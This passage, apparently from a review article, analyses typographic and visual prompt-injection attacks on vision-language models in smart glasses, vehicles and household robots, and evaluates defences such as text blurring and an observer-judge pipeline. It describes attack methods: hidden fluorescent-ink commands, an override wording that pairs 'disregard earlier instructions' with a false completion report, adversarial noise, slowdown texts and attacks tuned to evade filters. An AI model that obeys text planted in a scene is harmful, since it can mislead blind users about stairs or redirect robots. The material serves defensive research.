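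The staircase attack is the most dangerous because glasses of this kind could guide people who can't see the stairs or the sign. It succeeded 49% of the time on average across the 12 models, ranging from always on Qwen3-VL-235B to never on Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash was still vulnerable to the command to describe a person negatively, which worked on it 92% of the time.

The abstract gives maximum success rates of 96% in simulated settings and 60% in real ones, but the results for photographs include five rates of 100%. Each is for one task on one model, in bright photographs taken within 2 metres. Three are for Qwen3-VL-235B, one is for Gemini 2.5 Flash and one is for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Nearly all the rates in these results are multiples of 1/26, so 100% probably means 26 photographs out of 26.

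It is unclear what the 60% measures. The closest match is Qwen3-VL-235B's average at 1, 1.5 and 2 metres, which is 59.5%, but the paper doesn't make this connection. The 60% can't be the highest rate for any single condition, because the same model reached 67% at 1 metre and 79% with the text at the top right.

### Distance, angle and light

The vehicle and the glasses give two measurements of how written commands fade with distance. The table shows success rates in per cent.

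| Distance | Vehicle, GPT-4o | Vehicle, average of 6 models | Glasses, GPT-4o | Glasses, Qwen3-VL-235B | Glasses, average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 93 | 93 | 26 | 67 | 27 |
| 1.5 m | – | – | 24 | 62 | 25 |
| 2 m | 91 | 90 | 5 | 50 | 17 |
| 2.5 m | – | – | 0 | 29 | 13 |
| 3 m | 82 | 77 | – | – | – |
| 4 m | 70 | 60 | – | – | – |
| 5 m | 36 | 23 | – | – | – |

Both sets of success rates fall as the letters get smaller, but they start at very different levels. At 1 metre, GPT-4o followed the text 93% of the time on the vehicle and only 26% on the glasses. Distance can't explain that gap, but other differences between the tests might. PPIA addressed the assistant by name, used a looser criterion for success and set a different task, and its letters may have been larger. A success rate for GPT-4o is therefore hard to interpret without details of the sign, the task and the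 scoring.

Distance also gives a moving robot less protection than it gives a person standing still. When a vehicle drives towards a bag whose writing it couldn't read at 5 metres, the letters appear larger as it gets closer, and at 2 metres most of the models tested followed the written command. An attacker who knows the route can place the text along it.

A moderate viewing angle made little difference. On the vehicle, the average success rate was 92% from straight ahead, 91% at 20 degrees and 71% at 45 degrees. At 60 degrees it fell to 15%, so Ling and colleagues overstate their result in calling the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint. Their simulations had predicted 47% for the same models at that angle. On the glasses, the average was 22% from the front and 19% at 45 degrees.

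Lighting mattered even less. The vehicle's average fell from 91% in daytime to 86% at 9 p.m., and the glasses' average fell from 22% to 20% in dim rooms. Blur had a larger effect. When the vehicle shook on rough grass, its average fell from 92% to 41%.

In simulation, tilting the text by 45 degrees cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 48%. Ten volunteers still gave the tilted text the highest readability score, so people can read some signs that a model can't.

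### Text that people overlook

A camera can also pick up text that the wearer doesn't notice or understand. Li and colleagues printed commands in Chinese and German for users who don't read those languages. They also used fluorescent ink, which is invisible in ordinary light but appears under an ultraviolet lamp. They don't report separate success rates for either method, so it's unclear how much reliability an attacker loses by concealing the command.

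On some models, written commands work less often in languages other than English. GPT-4o followed PPIA's commands 95% of the time in English and 87% to 88% in Chinese, French and Spanish. On GPT-4 Turbo, success fell from 98% in English to between 19% and 24% in the other languages, and Llama 3.2 90B showed a similar drop. CHAI's results were more favourable to the attacker, with signs that worked in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish. Models that understand other languages better are probably more vulnerable to commands in those languages.

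An attacker who uses fluorescent ink relies more on timing than on any special ability of the camera. Under the lamp, the ink gives off visible light, so a person looking straight at it could see it too. But the attacker can light the text only at the right moment and then switch off the lamp, so anyone who investigates afterwards finds a wall that looks blank. A removable screen, which Burbano and colleagues also consider, has the same advantage but is easier to notice.

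### A robot that fetches the wrong thing

Robots can also act on a written word that isn't a command. Iranmanesh and Liu simulated a household robot that has to find a named object and carry it to a given place. They put a sticker with the object's name on a surface along the route, closer to the robot's starting point than the real object. This is a typographic attack, like the note on the apple, but here the wrong label leads to a physical action.

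Without an attack, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks, and in another 49 it failed only at the last step, putting the object down. The researchers tested the attack only on these 59 tasks, so that they could attribute any new error to the sticker. The attack succeeded in 40 of them, or 67.8%. In 37 cases the robot picked up the sticker itself, and in the other three it picked up a knife in front of the sticker.

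The figure applies to one design, in which Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to the robot's software to represent robots that recognise objects with such a model. The original software does not use CLIP to recognise objects, and printed words don't fool it. In the modified version, an object counts as the goal if its similarity to the goal's name is 0.28 or more. Real goals scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. The stickers scored in the same range as the real goals, so a higher threshold would have excluded both.

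The robot stores each accepted label in a three-dimensional map and doesn't check it again. In several runs it labelled the sticker, explored the room and then returned to the stored position. Memory seems to have protected the cars in the traffic-sign tests, but here it preserved a false label.

Iranmanesh and Liu propose confirming each label from several angles, checking it again just before grasping, and distrusting labels from areas that contain printed text. They tested none of these. The first two would probably help less than the third, because the sticker can be read from several angles and was still in view when the robot picked up the object, so the same classifier would likely repeat its mistake.

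Many other attacks on robots have been tested only in simulation. The 2026 survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* lists only simulated tests for PINA, a prompt injection attack on navigation agents, but lists tests in both simulation and physical scenes for CHAI.

### Text that slows a robot down

A sign can cause trouble even if the robot eventually makes the right decision. A VLM writes its answer one piece at a time, so a longer chain of reasoning takes longer. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, looked for texts that lengthen the reasoning and measured

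$$r = \frac{\text{time to answer with the text in view}}{\text{time to answer without it}}$$

The researchers combined pieces of text that raised dilemmas and demanded careful analysis, and kept recombining the most effective ones. Timing every full answer would have taken too long, so they scored each candidate by checking the first 32 tokens of its answer for words typical of long reasoning. This score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the full answering time.

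The four best texts increased the answering time of three models by factors of 1.15 to 6.96 on 3,000 road pictures. The team had developed the texts on Gemma 3, but they also slowed the other two models. In a physical test, text on an A3 sheet 1.9 metres from a small robot's camera slowed the models by factors of 4.74, 2.06 and 2.03. The robot stood still in an office, so the test didn't include motion blur or any consequences of a late decision.

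Random text had almost no effect, with slowdown factors between 0.97 and 1.04. The slowdown from other text varied widely. One text slowed Gemma 3 by a factor of 16.75 on a set of 100 pictures, but by a factor of less than 6.96 in the main test. The two tests used different pictures and averaging methods, and a few extreme cases can dominate this kind of average.

In one example, the model took 8.2 seconds to answer with a random text in view and 47.7 seconds with an optimised one. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 68 metres in the first case and almost 400 in the second. Even without an attack, the model is too slow for emergency braking, so the slowdown matters more for slower robots and for decisions such as choosing a route.

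Han and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, limits on time and answer length, after which a smaller model or a simple rule takes over. A limit would cap the delay, but an attacker could then trigger the fallback on purpose. If the fallback is to stop, the attacker can stop the robot with a sheet of paper.

### Blurring suspicious text

The simplest protection against text in a scene is to make it unreadable before the model receives the picture. Ling and colleagues tried hiding all text, hiding only text with certain keywords, and instructing the model to ignore some or all of the writing. Hiding all text worked best but would stop an assistant from reading street signs. Hiding only text with keywords worked less well, because a command to turn left may not contain any suspicious words.

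Li and colleagues made the choice with a language model instead. Their defence, TaCo-Guard, works in four steps:

1. A text reader finds all the writing in the picture.
2. A language model gives each piece of text a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a hostile instruction.
3. The system blurs every piece that scores above 0.7.
4. The VLM answers the user's question from the edited picture.

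The table shows attack success rates in per cent on the photographs, before and after the researchers added the defence.

| Attacker's aim | Average of 12 models, before | Average of 12 models, after | Qwen3-VL-235B, before | Qwen3-VL-235B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call a staircase flat ground | 49 | 8 | 100 | 15 |
| Give the wrong direction | 37 | 3 | 100 | 12 |
| Refuse the task | 34 | 4 | 100 | 15 |
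| Describe a person negatively | 25 | 3 | 69 | 4 |
| Describe an event negatively | 12 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Use an offensive word | 7 | 0 | 27 | 0 |

TaCo-Guard prevented most of the attacks on every task and needs no access to the VLM's weights. But 8% is still a high rate of false reassurance for a person who can't see the stairs. The commands were also openly worded as instructions, which the scoring model is meant to detect. A false exit arrow contains no instruction, so it might receive a low score.

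The team also tried a second defence inside the image encoder. It compares the vectors of the original picture with those of the blurred one and, where they differ strongly, moves the original vectors towards the blurred ones. In tests on the wrong-direction task, this lowered the success rate from 34.6% to 7.6% on Llama 3.2 11B and from 3.8% to zero on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. TaCo-Guard alone had produced the same figures. The second method uses the blurred picture as its reference, so it can't correct for text that TaCo-Guard missed, and these results give no reason to add it.

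The greatest uncertainty is how often TaCo-Guard blurs a sign that the user needs. Li and colleagues say that the system has a limited effect on ordinary use because it blurs selectively, but they don't report how many useful signs it blurs. Safety notices are especially at risk because many of them, like the attacks, are instructions. "Do not use these stairs" could come from an attacker or from a builder who has just removed a step, and the wording alone gives the scoring model little basis for distinguishing the two. If the system blurs the builder's notice, it hides the danger from someone who relies on the glasses to read it.

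## What happens when a defence meets an attack it was not built for

Blurring suspicious text does nothing to optimised noise, and JPEG compression leaves a large sign about as readable as before. Both defences did well in the tests described so far, but most of those tests used the kind of attack the defence was designed to stop. An attacker can switch to another kind, and few experiments measure how much the attacker gains by doing so.

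A paper from April 2026 reports attacks on two kinds of VLM agent, each attacked with written commands and with noise, and tests defences against both attacks. One agent edits photographs on request, for example by turning someone's hair pink. The other plans actions for a robot arm, such as putting a credit card on a shelf. The attacker tries to make the agent do something else, such as crop the photograph or drop the card.

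### Two attacks that work on different models

The written commands were white letters in the bottom right-hand corner of the picture. A plain command redirected a photo editor built on GPT-4o in 7.8% of cases. The team then tried six ways of introducing the command. The most effective combined a call to disregard earlier instructions with a false report that the task was finished, and succeeded 28.7% of the time on average. It succeeded 50.7% of the time when the command replaced the edit with a different kind of task, such as answering a question, but only 8.7% of the time when it asked for a different edit. When the team added a warning and a warning symbol, the average fell to 4.7%, perhaps because the additions obscured the actual command.

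For the noise, the team ran PGD on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, for up to 2,000 steps with a limit of 16/255. This redirected Qwen in 94.2% of cases, compared with 2.7% for random noise. The same noise rarely worked on other models, succeeding at most 14.2% of the time on InternVL and 1.3% on GPT-4o. Reaching 14.2% on InternVL required an extra term in the search that made the noise change less under JPEG compression, and without any extra terms the rate was 3.3%.

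Which form of attack is more dangerous therefore depends on the model and on what the attacker knows about it. On Qwen, noise succeeded 94% of the time and no wording reached 6%. On GPT-4o, the best wording succeeded 29% of the time and noise about 1%. The comparison was uneven, because the noise attacker had Qwen's weights, its standing instructions and at least an approximate version of the user's request, while the written command required none of these. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its 29% is a poor guide to current products.

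### Signs that the agent should obey

The team also put useful text in the pictures, including a notice that a photograph was copyrighted, a request not to edit it, and a warning that a table's paint was still wet. The user had mentioned none of this, but a good agent would take it into account. An agent that ignores all writing in a scene is safe from written commands, but it will also miss the warning and touch the wet paint with its gripper.

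Several models behaved much like that. In the team's summary of results for plain, undisguised text, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading signs, but also only 3.7% of the useful ones. DeepSeek-VL followed 0% of the misleading signs and 3.0% of the useful ones. These models ignored the signs when planning, even though most of the models tested could transcribe the text in more than 80% of the pictures. A benchmark that contained only attacks would rank GPT-5 and DeepSeek-VL at the top and GPT-4o, which followed 8% of the misleading signs and 65% of the useful ones, near the bottom.

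The researchers write that most models were more susceptible to misleading signs than to useful ones. Their summary shows the reverse for six of the seven models, all except Claude. The statement may be based on the robot tasks, where they found the agents most vulnerable, but it isn't accurate for the results as a whole.

Some defences make a model permanently unable to read text in images. *Dyslexify* (2025), which switches off the parts of CLIP that carry written words, raised accuracy by up to 22% on ImageNet photographs with misleading written labels and lowered it by less than 1% on ordinary ones. Recognising an ImageNet photograph does not require reading, so this small drop does not show how well the model would handle written warnings.

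### Five existing defences

The team tested five existing defences, but only one against both forms of attack. The first uses a text reader to extract any writing so that the model's own safety training can act on it. In the second, the VLM itself transcribes the writing. The third is a stricter filter that uses a VLM to look for embedded instructions, warnings or hidden content and removes whatever it finds. The other two clean the picture, one by JPEG compression and the other by reducing each colour value to 4 bits (16 levels).

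The table gives results in per cent for the photo editor. For misleading text and noise, it shows the version of the attack that did best against each defence. For useful text, it shows how often the agent heeded a plain notice. The last row is the team's own defence. A dash means the study reports no such test.

| Defence | Misleading text, GPT-4o | Useful text heeded, GPT-4o | Misleading noise, Qwen |
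|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 55.9 | 94.2 |
| Text reader | 5.3 | 34.0 | – |
| Transcription by the VLM | 13.8 | 70.7 | – |
| Filter that removes all instructions | 0 | 0 | 43.8 |
| JPEG compression | – | – | 8.0 |
| 16 colour levels | – | – | 4.7 |
| Observer and judge | 5.3 | 99.0 | 56.2 |

The filter stopped every written attack but also blocked every useful notice. Suppose an agent sees 1,000 signs, 10 of them hostile and 990 genuine warnings. Without a defence, it obeys about 3 of the hostile signs and heeds 553 of the warnings. With the filter, it ignores all 1,000. The filter is worth having only if one successful attack does more harm than about 190 ignored warnings. That may well be true for an agent that can empty a bank account, but it isn't for one that mostly needs to notice hazards such as wet floors.

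The filter was much weaker against noise. In its worst case, 43.8% of attacks still succeeded, and it flagged only 14.4% of the pictures as suspicious. Removing 14.4% of the attacks would have lowered the success rate from 94% to about 81%, so something else in the procedure, which the study doesn't identify, must have disturbed the noise too.

JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels appear very effective against noise. The researchers object that these methods may also suppress benign content, because compression cut the success of "useful" noise from 98.3% to 2.3%. This objection is weak because they had optimised that noise to make the agent act on a warning, whereas real warnings are written in letters, not invisible noise. Mild compression leaves letters readable unless they are very small.

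There is more reason to doubt the low success rates of noise after cleaning. The search penalised differences between the noisy picture and its compressed copy, but it never calculated the attack's success on the compressed copy. Adding that step restored most of the success of the illusions on ImageBind. An attacker who added it here would probably do much better than 8%.

The results marked with dashes are easier to predict by reasoning than those given as numbers. Lu and colleagues designed QuISE to return the model's original answer when it finds no relevant text, so it would not change the answer for a picture that contains only noise. Defences against noise should also do little against misleading text. Blurring or shrinking the text helped little in Lu's tests, and mild JPEG compression should help even less.

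A filter can also fail because it doesn't check the input that contains the attack. According to *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025), a survey of attacks on VLMs, several studies paired an innocent typed request with harmful instructions in a picture. This got past both keyword filters and filters that look for improbable strings of text, because they checked only the typed text. The survey adds that attackers can combine such pictures with noise, and concludes that defences focus too much on one modality.

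### An observer and a judge

The team's own defence splits the decision into three calls to the same VLM. The first, the observer, lists all the text, watermarks and symbols in the picture without acting on them. The second, the judge, compares this list with the user's request and classifies the sign as useful or misleading. The third, the planner, chooses the action and is told to ignore any sign classified as misleading. When the sign is classified as useful, the planner acts on it and no longer receives the user's request.

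The table shows how often each model followed plain misleading and useful signs, in per cent.

| Model | Misleading, no defence | Useful, no defence | Misleading, observer only | Misleading, both | Useful, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 65.0 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemini | 5.5 | 45.3 | 36.0 | 0.7 | 100 |
| Claude | 11.5 | 9.3 | 29.1 | 3.3 | 98.0 |
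| Qwen | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 90.0 |
| InternVL | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 |

The improvement on useful signs is very large. Elsewhere, the study reports GPT-4o's undefended rate for plain notices as 55.9% instead of 65%, so a ten-point gap between two conditions may mean little, but these gaps are far wider. The defence clearly failed with DeepSeek-VL: the judge was right in only 71% of cases, and the agent never heeded the request not to edit.

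Using an observer without a judge made six of the seven models more vulnerable. On Gemini, the success rate of misleading signs rose from 5.5% to 36%. The paper calls the effect a moderate reduction, which is true only of GPT-4o. Vulnerability probably rose because transcription moves the command from the picture into the text that the model reads, and several of these models give more weight to text. Adding a text reader to an agent could cause the same problem if nobody decides how its output will be handled. With a judge but no observer, Gemini and Claude ignored almost every useful sign.

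It's less clear whether the judge has learned to tell genuine signs from misleading ones. In the photo-editing tests, every useful sign forbids an edit, and every misleading one asks for some other action. A judge could score close to 100% with the rule "obey prohibitions, ignore requests", without considering whether a sign is genuine. An attacker could then stop the agent with a false prohibition. The judge's mistakes are also serious, because when it wrongly labels a sign "useful", the planner works from the attacker's sign alone.

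A few demonstrations suggest that the judge does more than apply this rule. When the team placed an artwork containing the word "stop" near a real robot arm, an unprotected GPT-4o refused a legitimate request. With the observer and judge, it carried out the request. It also heeded a handwritten note about wet paint that the unprotected agent had ignored. In edited street scenes, the defence ignored a billboard that seemed to tell the car to turn right and obeyed a "Road Closed" sign. These are single cases without success rates, and the picture often contained a hint about the right response. In a drone test, for example, a sign said the roof was safe for landing, but people were visibly standing on it.

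The picture gives no such help when a notice closes a staircase that looks sound, so the judge can't distinguish a builder's warning from a prank any better than the text-blurring defence TaCo-Guard can. The researchers acknowledge the related problem that attackers may imitate the tone of an official notice. A robot could check the building's maintenance records or ask its user. If it can do neither, it seems best to risk the harmless mistake, which for the stairs means obeying the sign. For an ambulance facing a false "Road Closed" sign, it might mean ignoring the sign.

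### What the certificate covers

The observer and judge gave poor protection against noise. Misleading noise still redirected Qwen in 56.2% of cases in the worst test and 33.6% in the best. In the worst test the judge was right 54.8% of the time, little better than chance. This isn't surprising, since the observer looks for signs and the noise contains none. The researchers nevertheless conclude that their design protects diverse models against both forms of attack, with an attack success rate below 3%. Those claims fit the results for plain written commands much better than the results for noise, or even for the best disguised text, which had a success rate of 5.3%.

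The paper also claims certified robustness, based on randomised smoothing, to noise within a limit. The certificate can't cover the successful attacks behind that 56.2%, because a valid certificate for noise of this size would have made them impossible. A change of 16/255 to every value of a 224 by 224 picture is also 38 times as long as the certified radius in the earlier smoothing example.

There is no such certificate for written signs. The team argues instead that an attacker has to deceive both the observer and the judge, which makes an attack harder. This is reasonable up to a point, but a false sign can work without deceiving the observer. If the observer transcribes the sign accurately and the judge accepts what it says, the attack succeeds.

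Compressing the picture before it reaches the observer should combine the strengths of two defences. The researchers recommend combining methods but give no figures for compression followed by the observer and judge. Their design already needs three model calls per decision instead of one, which is a problem for a moving car, though compression would add almost no further delay.

### Noise-trained encoders and written words

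Adversarial training changes the encoder permanently, so it could in principle also affect how the model responds to words. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) built LLaVA on large encoders that other researchers had trained on altered web pictures. It reports an improvement of over 10% against jailbreaks, and Westerhoff and colleagues cite it as evidence that such encoders also help against typographic attacks.

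Part of that help may come from poor reading. On questions about text in unaltered pictures, LLaVA scored 44.1% with the original CLIP encoder and 24.3% with the largest noise-trained one. A model that misses so much of the writing in pictures will miss some of the attacks, and some of the warnings. To separate resistance from poor reading, an experiment would have to measure how often misleading words succeed in pictures where the model can read them. The scores for ordinary reading show only where poor reading is a plausible explanation.

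It is less plausible for ΔCLIP, the encoder that Wang and colleagues trained on altered pictures from the beginning. In their comparison at equal picture size, LLaVA scored 45.1% on questions about text with ΔCLIP and 46.1% with the original encoder, which shows that a model can resist noise and still read. ΔCLIP may not resist false labels, however. Parts of the target sentences seemed to emerge in attacks on Wang's most robust models, apparently because the search uses letters once fine noise stops working. Wang's team suspects that training on pictures with misleading text would make the models more robust still, and leaves this to future work.

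Such training would need pictures with true labels as well as false ones, in scenes where the model can tell the difference. If the pictures contain only false labels, the model learns to ignore all labels, including useful ones. Deng and colleagues similarly mixed correct and false descriptions in their training examples.

Simpler defences also fail to transfer. Westerhoff's group found that a "safer" prompt made VLMs no less susceptible to typographic attacks. A more robust encoder did not clearly help LLaVA either, so a defence that works on one part of a system needs to be tested again in the full system.

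### Attackers who study the defence

An attacker can get around a defence by switching to another form of attack or, with more effort, by keeping the same form and tailoring the attack to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *The Attacker Moves Second*, testing 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used gradient search, reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers, and put considerable effort into tuning these methods to each defence. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

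Nasr's team attacked language models with text, so the percentages don't carry over to signs in a camera picture. A person who writes on a wall gets fewer tries than a program that can send thousands of prompts, and some of those tries fail because of angle, distance or blur. But the observer and judge turn the sign into text and ask a language model to assess it, which is much the same kind of defence as the ones Nasr's team broke.

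The April 2026 results show the same effect on a small scale, even though nobody adapted the attacks. Of the seven wordings, the one that worked best on an undefended GPT-4o succeeded only 0.7% of the time against the observer and judge. A command with a simple warning symbol, which had done poorly without the defence, succeeded 5.3% of the time. When the VLM only transcribed the text, the wording that had worked best without a defence fell to 6.0%, but another still succeeded 13.8% of the time. Testing only the wording that worked best on the undefended model would have made both defences look better than they are.

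### Averages and the attacker's choice

Many evaluations end with an average over several attacks. Suppose noise succeeds against a system 5% of the time, written commands 20% and false signs 60%. The average is about 28%. This is the right figure for an attacker who picks a form at random, but few attackers will. One who knows the system uses false signs and succeeds 60% of the time. One who can try all three succeeds if any of them works, and if the outcomes are independent, the probability is

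$$1 - (1-0.05)(1-0.20)(1-0.60) = 1 - 0.304 \approx 70\%$$

If the attacks are not independent, the result lies between 60% and 85%. It is 60% if the other two attacks work only in cases where a false sign also works, and 85% if no two of the three attacks work in the same case.

Suppose the developer can make only one improvement. The table compares a perfect defence against noise with an imperfect one that cuts the success rate of false signs to 10%.

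| Situation | Average | Attacker picks the best form | Attacker tries all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 28% | 60% | 70% |
| Noise never works | 27% | 60% | 68% |
| False signs work 10% of the time | 12% | 20% | 32% |

The perfect defence makes little difference because it blocks an attack that the attacker had no reason to use. Once the imperfect defence is in place, written commands become the attacker's best choice, and further work on defending against false signs would help little until the developer has dealt with the commands.

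The calculation assumes that the attacker can use all three forms and that each does equal harm when it succeeds. Someone who can only put up posters can't add noise to a video stream, so the developer of a street robot may reasonably leave that row out. Differences in harm can also reverse the ranking. Suppose a false sign only causes a wrong description, while a command makes the agent send private files to the attacker and does ten times the damage. If the sign's damage counts as 1, the expected damage per attempt is 0.6 for the sign and 2 for the command. Limiting what the agent may do lowers the figure for the command whatever form it takes, while a filter built for one form can't do this for the others.
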